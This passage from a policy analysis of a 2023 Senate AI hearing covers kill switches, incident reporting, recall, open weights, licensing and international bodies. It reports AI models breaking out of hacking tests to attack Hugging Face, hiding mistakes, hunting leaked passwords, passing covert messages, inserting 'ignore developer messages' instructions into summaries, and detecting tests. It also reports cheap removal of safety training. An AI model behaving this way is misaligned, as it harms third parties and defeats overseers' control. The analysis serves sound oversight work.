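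The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it works again, so an attacker, or a model, gains nothing by disabling the switch. By November the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down.

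Control Room is a serious piece of engineering, and research computers were the right place to begin, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. But the 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job, so they exclude the time it takes to notice that anything is wrong. Anthropic took seven months to discover its first intrusion. Control Room also works by withholding OpenAI's own computing power, so it could not stop a model that had copied its weights to someone else's server.

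### The break-in rule and the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face shows how Russell's trigger would work in practice. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models broke out of internal hacking tests that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards, and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

The termination obligation would clearly have applied, since the models had broken into computers that belonged to someone else. But breaking into computers was also their assignment, and a rule that required termination at every break-in would end a hacking test as soon as it began to succeed. The rule would therefore have to separate permitted targets from everything else, and the monitoring would have to detect when a model went beyond them. Permitted targets are easy enough to define in advance, but it is hard to detect when a model goes beyond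 them, particularly when it has already escaped from the system monitoring it.

Recall is poorly suited to cases where a model reaches external systems during testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its August changes because an unreleased model had done this, so there was no product to withdraw. Even if a model were already on sale, the company could reply that customers used a version with safeguards that the testers had removed. If regulators recalled it anyway, they would punish the company for testing rigorously, and other companies would learn to test less rigorously.

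It would make more sense to apply the termination obligation to every model, released or not, and to reserve recall for faults that investigators can reproduce in the version on sale. OpenAI responded by tightening its network controls and pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Russell's recall power would not have required that pause, because it concerned products on the market.

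### Incident reports

Blumenthal pointed out that an AI company could keep an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" incident entirely to itself. He cited aviation as the model, since the Federal Aviation Administration collects accident and incident reports, which warn the public, discourage companies from selling unsafe products and help officials with oversight. He asked whether AI companies should have a similar duty, and all three witnesses nodded. Amodei did not think a reporting duty would inhibit innovation. Anthropic was already piloting a way to warn other developers about dangers it found, though he noted that this was less about telling the public.

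Russell said that reporting had to come before recall. But the prospect of a recall also gives a company a reason not to report problems. General Motors knew about faulty ignition switches for roughly a decade before it recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Aviation reduces this problem with a separate reporting channel. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish anyone, has taken confidential reports from pilots and others, and those who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Nobody at the hearing mentioned this system, and AI has no real equivalent.

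Legislators have since adopted the basic idea:

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State officials |
| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European Commission's AI Office |
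| OpenAI's own policy, since September 2026 | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |

No federal law imposes such a duty on developers of general-purpose models, and the state laws cover less than Blumenthal described. California counts harm from a catastrophic risk as a critical incident. It also counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, but only if someone dies or is injured. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. California also keeps individual reports confidential, so they cannot serve as the consumer warning Blumenthal wanted.

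Much of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported cases that included models hiding their mistakes, searching for leaked passwords to online services and using an internal software store as a message board. In one case an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into its own summaries, 27 of them in all. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

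OpenAI adopted its new deadlines at the same time. Kai Chen, a research lead there, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Under the policy, any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leadership if overruled. OpenAI still decides which incidents qualify and can delay details for legal or security reasons, whereas officials set those terms under the aviation model.

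Even mandatory duties need someone to enforce them. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The dispute may have been the first test of the law, which had been in force for about six weeks.

### Who can order a withdrawal today

The closest equivalent to Russell's recall power is in the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the Act, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers systems that customers already have. Before making such a request, the Commission can negotiate with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover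 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

Under the Act, officials evaluate a model and then judge what is necessary, rather than withdrawing it automatically for any behaviour on a list. This avoids clearing the market of models over errors such as an invented story about a mayor, but it gives companies less certainty than Russell's list about which behaviours would lead to withdrawal. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's code, so at least one developer is already organising its safety work around such rules.

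Italy's data protection authority had in effect recalled a chatbot before the hearing. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Service resumed about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. This matched the sequence Russell proposed, except that the authority asked for specific repairs rather than proof that nothing would go wrong again.

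Federal agencies in the United States can force companies to withdraw AI systems only in limited cases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can recall driving software because it is part of a car. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they built with improperly obtained data, such as the face-recognition models of the photo app Everalbum in 2021. No federal agency has a general power to withdraw a chatbot because it helps with weapons or breaks into computers.

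### Models that anyone can download

All of these powers work only if someone controls the model. Amodei told the senators that a company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a customer who abuses it and change what it will do, but gives up that control when it publishes the weights. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Nobody has a list of the people who hold copies, and each copy keeps working whatever its maker or a regulator decides.

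Italy faced this problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the underlying model's weights and run them.

Bengio raised the problem during a discussion of elections. Training a large model might cost $100 million, he said, but someone who downloads it can adapt it very cheaply to a new task, such as posing as an internet troll. He first said he did not know how to fix this but, when Blumenthal pressed him, suggested that companies stop releasing large pretrained models. He said government could make this happen because so few companies were able to build them. In his prepared statement, he proposed limiting access to the most capable models and their source code to licensed people and organisations. He wanted many of the licence holders to have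 a duty to spread the benefits, so that a few corporations would not gain too much power.

He told the subcommittee that he had been "a staunch advocate of open source" throughout his career and that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, because a rich criminal could use a university's published code to train a much larger system.

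Later work supported his point about cost. In October 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that it had cost them less than $200 to undo the safety training of the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released a week before the hearing.

Amodei thought small and medium open models were acceptable, and that even the largest ones released by then carried fairly limited risks. He worried about the risks in two or three years if companies kept releasing bigger ones. He also disliked the term "open source" because it suggested small developers improving each other's work, while these models came from large companies and had cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought those companies should have different obligations.

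The distinction was sensible in 2023, but a size limit, like a compute threshold, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A rule based on tested abilities would last longer, provided the testers also tried to remove the safeguards, as a criminal would.

### The case for releasing weights

No witness at the hearing spoke in favor of open release, although Blumenthal acknowledged that it had advantages. Its defenders have good arguments. Outside researchers can examine and retrain open models in ways that no company allows with its commercial ones. Højmark and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to study reward-seeking. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own computers without sending private records to anyone. Because the supplier cannot recall the model, it also cannot raise the price or switch the model off. And open models reduce the power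 of the "one or two or three corporations" that Hawley feared would control AI.

Another common argument, that openness lets many people look for faults, is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software. Nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code to find and correct a mistake, and releasing a corrected version does not remove copies of the old one.

The central dispute is how much danger a release adds to what already exists. If an attacker could find the same information with a search engine, keeping a model closed gives up the benefits of release for little gain in safety. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions on open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan went further and encouraged open models. The EU's AI Act exempts providers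 of open models from some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

Evidence since then has mostly supported Bengio. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed ones. Parekh estimated the American lead at nine months. If the gap in biology is similar, an open model without Anthropic's filters could match Claude Mythos 5 by about March 2027. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 able to help people make known weapons. The gap in biology may well be larger, since general test scores do not measure it, but developers and governments should assume that the protections on closed models only delay misuse.

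Bengio's remedy has also become harder to apply. In 2023 he could say that very few companies were able to train such models and cite the seven that had just been at the White House. An American ban on new releases would now not affect the strongest open models.

Amodei wanted Congress to challenge advocates of open release to make safeguards that users could not easily remove. Researchers have made some progress. In August 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, so that it never learned the material. This safeguard withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than ordinary safeguards do. The model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied to it.

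That month OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before publishing the weights. It released the model after concluding that even that version fell short of the company's "High" threshold. This kind of test matters most for open models, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published.

### Uranium in the supermarket

Since nobody can recall an open model, Russell thought the open-source community should start to consider whether it was liable for releasing things that were "ripe for misuse". He asked the senators to imagine a corporation that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets. He said the seller would bear some liability if a customer bought several pounds and built a bomb, even if the packet warned against putting more than three ounces in one place. He also wanted investigators to be able to trace a harmful output to the model that produced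 it and to that model's origin, because otherwise a victim would not know whom to sue.

The comparison with enriched uranium works well for a model distinguished mainly by its ability to help with weapons. It works less well for a general-purpose language model, which, unlike uranium, has many household uses. Courts are often reluctant to blame a seller for a customer's crime if the product is useful and the crime was hard to foresee. But a developer that had read the warnings of 2023, or its own test results, would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a customer using its model to help with weapons.

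Like recall, liability is of limited use when the harm is enormous, because no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. For smaller harms, American courts are still working out the rules. In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation suit that Russell had cited, brought by a radio host, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The warning helped OpenAI much more than Russell thought a label should help the uranium seller in his example. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide.

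The EU's revised product liability law treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. The law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for defects, but if a criminal downloads an exempt model's weights and uses them directly, the victim can sue only the criminal.

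## Licences, a regulator and agreements between countries

Russell and Bengio wanted Congress to create a new agency that would license AI developers. In his prepared statement, Amodei suggested that NIST oversee testing and did not mention licences. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, when Hawley asked for his priorities, Amodei said he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created an agency or extended the powers of existing ones, but insisted that Congress act fast.

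NIST could have started quickly, because it already existed and employed measurement specialists. But it mostly publishes voluntary standards, and it can't fine a company or keep a product off the market. Congress would have had to give it those powers or pair it with an agency that had them.

A new agency takes longer to issue rules. President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. On that schedule, an AI agency created on the day of the hearing would have issued its first major rules in early 2026, near the end of the period Amodei had set for having restraints in place.

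### What a licence would cover

Russell wanted the government to license providers and keep a register of their systems. He thought this need not be a heavy burden. An American restaurant needs about ten permits, he wrote, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Bengio wanted licences for individuals as well as companies. He compared access to powerful AI with flying a passenger jet or holding a security clearance, which authorities allow only for people they judge skilled and trustworthy.

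A licence depends on how the company behaves as well as on tests of individual models. An agency could suspend the licence of a company that hid an incident, even if its latest model had passed every test.

The restaurant comparison is imperfect because a health inspector can measure a fridge's temperature, and everyone roughly agrees how cold it should be, but Russell had conceded that nobody could yet write such a criterion for existential risk. CSET similarly wrote that licensing AI firms, as the senators later proposed, would first require clear definitions. Early licences would therefore have depended mostly on things officials could check, such as security and record-keeping, and a company could have met every requirement and still built a dangerous model.

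China has run a permit system for chatbots since August 2023. Companies must register a service with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer it to the public, and hundreds have done so, which shows that officials can review language models in large numbers. But the review also covers political content, so it gives the government control over what the models may output.

### Reasons for a single agency

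Russell thought an agency would bring badly needed AI experts into the federal government. He also thought AI was changing too fast for Congress to write every rule into a statute, so someone else needed the power to make some of them. He cited the EU's AI Act, which was drafted without considering large language models and needed an entire section added to cover them. Some member states then proposed rewriting the Act's definition of AI. He argued that Congress would eventually have to create an agency anyway if AI became a large part of the economy.

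Both professors also wanted a single body to represent the United States abroad on AI. Bengio told the subcommittee that ten agencies regulating different forms of AI could be useful, but that one agency had to coordinate with other countries. Existing regulators know their own fields better than an AI agency would, so the Food and Drug Administration, for example, is better placed to judge software that reads X-rays. But the case for a new agency is strongest for general-purpose models, because their developers can't list all the uses in advance and no existing regulator covers them.

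Flexible rules still need a basis in law. Bengio recommended Canada's draft AI act, which set broad objectives in the statute and left the details to regulations. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

In June 2024 the US Supreme Court made this approach riskier by ruling that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress told an AI agency to prevent "unacceptable risk", and five years later the agency applied those words to a new kind of system, a developer could ask a judge to read them more narrowly. Congress can still delegate the decision, but it has to do so clearly, and that takes some of the foresight that Russell and Bengio said legislators lacked.

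### Capture and the advantage of size

Blumenthal supported an agency but worried that the industry would come to control it. He told the witnesses that "agencies become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and that AI was too important for this to happen.

Aviation, which the witnesses often used as a model, has had this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes of the aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An AI agency would probably depend on companies even more, because they employ most of the experts, pay them far more than the government can, and control the models that officials would need to examine.

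Licences can also protect large companies from competition. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, and a start-up with $10 million spends half. Altman of OpenAI had recommended a licensing agency to the subcommittee in May, which added to this concern. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published that September, Bengio (2023) acknowledged that licensing requirements and limits on open release could concentrate power and harm democracy, so he wanted many licence holders to have a duty to serve the public.

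This objection is strong against a licence for every AI developer but much weaker against one only for frontier developers. The same $5 million would add only 5% to the $100 million training cost that Bengio gave the senators. The price of chips already keeps most small companies out. Exempting small developers would therefore answer much of the objection. But officials who deal with only three or four licensed companies may become reluctant to let any of them fail.

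The most ambitious proposal for an agency came in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it. The bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced development until the department had written its rules. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who evade the bans and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

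Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the department would have Cabinet rank. That would give it authority within the government but little independence, since a president can dismiss a Cabinet secretary at any time. The bill also has poor prospects. Axios had already judged in August, in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), that AI legislation led by a progressive like Sanders was unlikely to become law in this Congress.

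### The right to sue

Blumenthal's answer to regulatory capture was a *private right of action*, which lets an injured person sue a company without waiting for an agency to act. He acknowledged that the witnesses were not lawyers but asked them to support the idea, and they nodded. Hawley had argued similarly in his opening remarks that rights mean nothing to people who can't get into court to enforce them.

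Lawsuits can still restrain a company that has won over its regulator, because the company can't win over everyone it might harm. They can also force it to hand over internal documents that the regulator never requested.

Russell gave an example of weak enforcement that partly undermines this case. He told Senator Blackburn that companies committed hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year, possibly a trillion, by making automated calls to people on the national Do Not Call list. That number was far too high, since the call-blocking company YouMail counted about 55 billion automated calls of every kind in 2023. Americans have been able to sue over many unwanted calls since 1991, for up to $1,500 a call, yet the calls continue, partly because the callers are hard to find and often abroad. Frontier developers are much easier to find, so lawsuits should work better against them, but a criminal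 running an altered open-weight model may be as hard to find as a robocaller.

Suing also takes years, and the victim has to prove that the AI system caused the harm. The right to sue is therefore a useful check on a captured agency when the harm is fraud, defamation or a breach of privacy, but, like other forms of liability, it is a poor defence against a pandemic.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have kept returning to the idea, and in July 2025 they introduced a bill that would let people sue AI companies that train on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, published by Hawley's office, Blumenthal said consumers needed legal tools and should not be "relying on government enforcement alone".

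### The framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a plan for legislation on 8 September 2023, six weeks after the hearing, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Under the one-page text from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

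To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of serious incidents. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules. The framework would also let people sue companies for harm, and it included export controls, labels for deepfakes and the right to know when one is dealing with a machine, which Russell had called for.

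The framework left out recall, money for research on measuring AI risks, defences against rogue AI, an international treaty and any rule on nuclear weapons. It also changed the meaning of "safety brakes", which Blumenthal had used at the hearing for a way to shut down a system that was spreading out of control. In the framework, the phrase meant telling people when AI was making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review.

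The framework's testing rule was also weaker than Amodei's. It required developers to maintain a testing programme but did not require models to pass. The oversight body, which did not yet exist, might have added a pass mark when it wrote the licence conditions, so the senators were leaving the hardest decision to that body.

### Safety rules for all, defences for allies

US licensing does not stop anyone from building a dangerous system elsewhere. Bengio told Blumenthal that even an American "rogue actor" might move to a country without rules, so he proposed cooperation at two levels.

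The first level was a set of basic safety rules for every country, agreed through a body such as the United Nations. He wanted a treaty and a UN agency to standardise who may use powerful systems and what protections they need. National regulators would enforce the minimum standards, and countries would use trade barriers to pressure those that did not comply.

Nine days after the hearing, Bengio wrote to a federal advisory committee that talks with China should be the "immediate and primary action" (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He wanted the two governments to agree on how to manage AI risks and how to revise their standards as research advanced. They would also promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or to destabilise each other's government or economy. Other countries could join afterwards, and poorer ones would be offered a share of AI's benefits as a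 reason to sign.

The second level was research on defences against rogue AI, shared only among allies. He suggested starting with the G7 or with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The research would be secret because a rogue system with internet access could read any published defence and plan around it.

The two levels conflict because an AI system good enough to defeat a superhuman attacker could probably also carry out an attack, and China would have only the allies' word that they did not intend one. Bengio proposed rules forbidding the laboratories to seek military or economic dominance, but outsiders could not easily check whether the laboratories followed them while the research was secret. China might therefore reasonably respond by starting its own programme, which would be the arms race Bengio wanted to avoid.

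### Several laboratories in several countries

Bengio wanted several laboratories rather than one central one, because nobody yet knew how to build these defences. Different teams could try different approaches and share their results within the network. He also worried that a democracy controlling the most powerful AI might stop being a democracy, or that one of the laboratories might create a rogue AI by accident. In either case, the other members would need systems of similar strength to counter the threat.

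The laboratories would be non-profit and independent, though governments would provide most of the money. Bengio wrote in his essay that profit could distort their work. For example, an AI that can't act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, so a company competing for customers would be tempted to build one that can. Governments could also be tempted to use a breakthrough against rivals abroad or opponents at home. Bengio wanted the member countries to negotiate the funding together so that none of them could attach conditions allowing such uses.

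Adding laboratories raises the chance that at least one loses control of a system. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one accident among five laboratories is about 23%, while the chance that all five fail is roughly one in three million. Bengio's network is therefore safer than a single laboratory only if the other four can contain the damage when one fails. Sharing methods also makes the failures less independent, because the laboratories may all copy the same mistake.

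No government has set up such a network. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that works on AI systems designed not to pursue goals of their own. It began with about $30 million, mostly from philanthropists. It matches his description of a single laboratory but lacks the public funding and the partners abroad.

### The hundredfold estimate

Bengio wanted these defences because he did not expect regulation to be enough, even if it made a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. He gave the subcommittee no calculation for that estimate. The figure is not in his prepared statement, and the September essay makes the same argument without a number.

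He also gave no starting probability. If the danger was 10% before regulation, a hundredfold cut would leave 0.1%. If the disaster killed everyone, the expected loss at 0.1% would still be eight million lives, and he thought the world needed a second line of defence because of this remaining risk. A legislator can't tell from his estimate which rules would produce the reduction, or how much of it would remain if only some countries adopted them. The estimate is best read as a strong opinion that regulation would help a great deal.

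### Models for an international body

Bengio wanted a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Russell thought a coordinating body was essential but did not choose between the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). For safety research, he mentioned proposals for an organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also cited the agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as evidence that countries could cooperate on a shared danger.

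| Model | What it can inspect | How countries enforce the rules | What it funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and sites under its safeguards agreements | It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Help with peaceful nuclear technology |
| ICAO | How well governments oversee aviation | Governments can restrict airlines from countries with poor oversight | Some technical help |
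| IMO | How well governments apply shipping rules | Ports can inspect and detain foreign ships | Some technical help |
| CERN | Nothing outside its own work | It makes no rules for others | Shared research facilities |
| CFC agreement | Mostly countries' own reports | Members restrict trade with countries outside it | Poorer countries' switch to substitutes |

The IAEA has the strongest inspectors, but AI would be harder for them to monitor. They can weigh plutonium, and they treat eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. A model's weights may fit on a portable drive, so inspectors would have to count chips and check data centres instead. The agency mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The most powerful AI systems come from the United States and China, so an IAEA for AI would have to begin with nuclear-armed states, which the IAEA mostly does not inspect.

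ICAO fits the rest of Bengio's plan better than the IAEA, the agency he named. ICAO sets international standards, national regulators apply them, and access to foreign markets gives countries a reason to comply. The United States, for instance, does not let foreign airlines start new services there if their home country fails a US safety assessment. Governments could treat AI companies the same way if they first agreed on what good oversight was.

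CERN has no power over anyone outside it, but it lets countries share costs that would be hard to bear alone. Russell thought an AI version could coordinate and fund safety research without a central site. The CERN model would suit open research better than it would suit Bengio's secret defences, because CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

### Russell on China and nuclear launch

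When Blumenthal asked who America's closest competitors were, Russell named Britain first, mainly because of DeepMind in London. He thought Chinese developers were some way behind, although China's government had publicly declared its aim to lead the world and probably invested more public money than the US government. China was strongest at recognising faces, voices and the way people walk. Russell had sat on a panel that gave awards to China's top 50 AI start-ups, and he thought state security was the main customer of about 40 of them.

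Russell expected China's universities to struggle with basic research because officials made academics meet numerical targets for publications. Blumenthal replied that it was hard to produce a superhuman thinking machine "if you don't allow humans to think". This was a reasonable description of China in 2023 but a poor guide to the next three years, in which Chinese companies came to lead the world in open-weight models. It is also weak evidence of whether China would sign an agreement. Russell thought every state had an interest in keeping AI under human control, whether it was ahead or behind in developing it.

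In a note to his prepared statement, Russell proposed banning AI from the nuclear launch chain, an agreement he thought was within reach. A general ban on autonomous weapons looked politically difficult, but he wrote that the United States and China had both said AI should not decide on a nuclear launch. Neither country would give up much by agreeing to keep AI out of the launch chain, since no leader has much reason to hand over that decision.

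In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement includes no inspections or penalties, and Russia did not join it. It is also narrower than Russell's ban because it does not cover AI systems that only analyse radar data or recommend a response. An officer with a few minutes to act might still follow such a system's recommendation, and Bengio had warned about this kind of misplaced trust. A ban on AI in the whole launch chain would cover these systems, but neither country would let the other inspect its command computers to verify compliance.

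### From Bletchley to Washington

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted no duties. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi gave more attention to innovation and economic benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025.

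The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report, which Bengio chairs. The 2026 edition has 220 pages and contributions from 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. It warns that advances in AI have increased the threat of biological weapons, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Governments can use it as a common account of the evidence, though it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio (2025) argues in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* that countries should manage the most advanced AI as a global public good.

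Government testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed a network in 2024. They compare methods and run joint tests, which should make it easier for one country to trust another's results. The network can't inspect a company or block a model, and China is not a member.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can make rules, so both are much weaker than the agency Bengio wanted. The United States opposes anything stronger. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported.

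| Measure | Binding force |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None |
| International safety report, since 2024 | None; it informs governments |
| Network of testing institutes, since 2024 | None over companies or countries |
| Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024 | Binds countries that ratify it, with an exemption for national security |
| EU AI Act, since 2024 | Binds companies that supply AI in the European Union |
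| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political only |
| UN panel and dialogue, since 2025 | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Political only |

The EU's AI Act has the most practical force. It is a regional law rather than an agreement with China or the United States, but American and Chinese companies must follow it to sell in the EU. That is close to the commercial pressure Bengio had in mind.

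American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little public result. Days after his UN speech, Trump hosted Xi in Washington. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round scheduled for November 2026, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit and described China's one-page statement as light on details.

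The incident channel could still be useful. In 2026 several American models broke into real computer systems during tests that their developers thought were contained. If one of those systems had belonged to the Chinese military, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But a channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

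A channel also deals with an incident after it has begun. During the same visit, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington that summer to support an international effort to pace development. Trump and Xi agreed to neither proposal. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

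## How the senators received the arguments

Amodei, Bengio and Russell came to warn about misuse and loss of control, and most of their proposals needed Congress to act, but most of the senators' questions to them were about other topics.

Only four senators asked questions. Blumenthal, who had got off a plane less than an hour earlier, said that many senators were flying back that day, which may explain the thin attendance.

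### What each senator asked

Blumenthal was the only senator who directly addressed extinction. He said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. He told the witnesses, as praise, that their statements reinforced these fears.

His first question, though, was about the 2024 election. Russell answered that someone could give a language model everything a person had published, ask it for a disinformation campaign aimed at that person, and repeat this "for a million people before lunch". He mentioned a proposal to keep an encrypted copy of everything a model writes, so that a platform could check whether a text came from a machine. Bengio pointed out that some people with open-weight models would disobey a law on marking AI content, and they could ignore Russell's encrypted store too. He wanted social media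 accounts restricted to people who had proved their identity, ideally in person.

Hawley wanted to know who controlled the technology. After establishing the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, he asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said Google was not doing so at the time and that he could not speak about the future. Hawley later raised a *Wall Street Journal* article about workers in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT. They earned an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, though OpenAI said it had believed they were paid more than $12. Amodei replied that constitutional AI, in which one copy of a model helps to train another, reduced the need for such work. He believed that more than 75% of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada, all of them paid more than California's minimum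 wage.

Klobuchar chaired the Rules Committee, where she was working on bills about AI in elections. She thought a small label at the end of a fake video of a candidate would come too late. Russell suggested a big red frame around any machine-made image, comparing this to the rules that make credit card companies print their main charges in large type. Klobuchar objected that a credit card was nothing like a false report of a nuclear explosion. She also asked about callers who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money. Amodei said this was already illegal and that he would favour stronger protections. Bengio thought the penalties for counterfeiting people should be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money.

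Her last subject was a bill that would make social media companies share data with researchers. Russell said his group had negotiated with a large platform for three years, and the company backed out at the end. An official at the OECD told him he was about the tenth person to report the same experience.

Blackburn asked about privacy and about musicians in her state, Tennessee. She said the country singer Martina McBride had tried to build a playlist on Spotify and had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman appeared. Blackburn treated song recommendation programs and frontier models alike as AI, though they have little in common. When she asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Russell said no.

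### A count of the questions

The table sorts the questions in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record by subject. A run of questions from one senator on one subject counts once, no matter how many follow-ups it had or how many witnesses answered. Opening statements, rhetorical questions and the final invitation to comment do not count. That gives 20 runs: eight by Blumenthal, five by Hawley, four by Klobuchar and three by Blackburn.

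| Subject | Runs of questions | Who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Making and enforcing rules | 6 | Blumenthal (lawsuits, incident reports, testers' qualifications), Hawley (priorities for Congress), Klobuchar (data for researchers), Blackburn (self-regulation) |
| Privacy, personal data and creative work | 3 | Blackburn (privacy, musicians), Hawley (payment for personal data) |
| Elections | 2 | Blumenthal, Klobuchar |
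| Scams and copied voices | 2 | Klobuchar |
| Company power and working conditions | 2 | Hawley |
| China, Taiwan and foreign competitors | 2 | Hawley, Blumenthal |
| Loss of control | 2 | Blumenthal (defences against superhuman AI, safety brakes) |
| Open-weight models | 1 | Blumenthal |
| Biological weapons | 0 | Nobody |

Nine of the 20 runs concerned familiar harms such as fraud, election lies, lost privacy and bad working conditions. Both runs on loss of control came from Blumenthal. No senator asked about biological weapons as a separate subject, even though Amodei had spent most of his opening remarks on them. Blumenthal mentioned a pandemic virus when he asked about superhuman AI, and Anthropic's biology study when he asked about testers.

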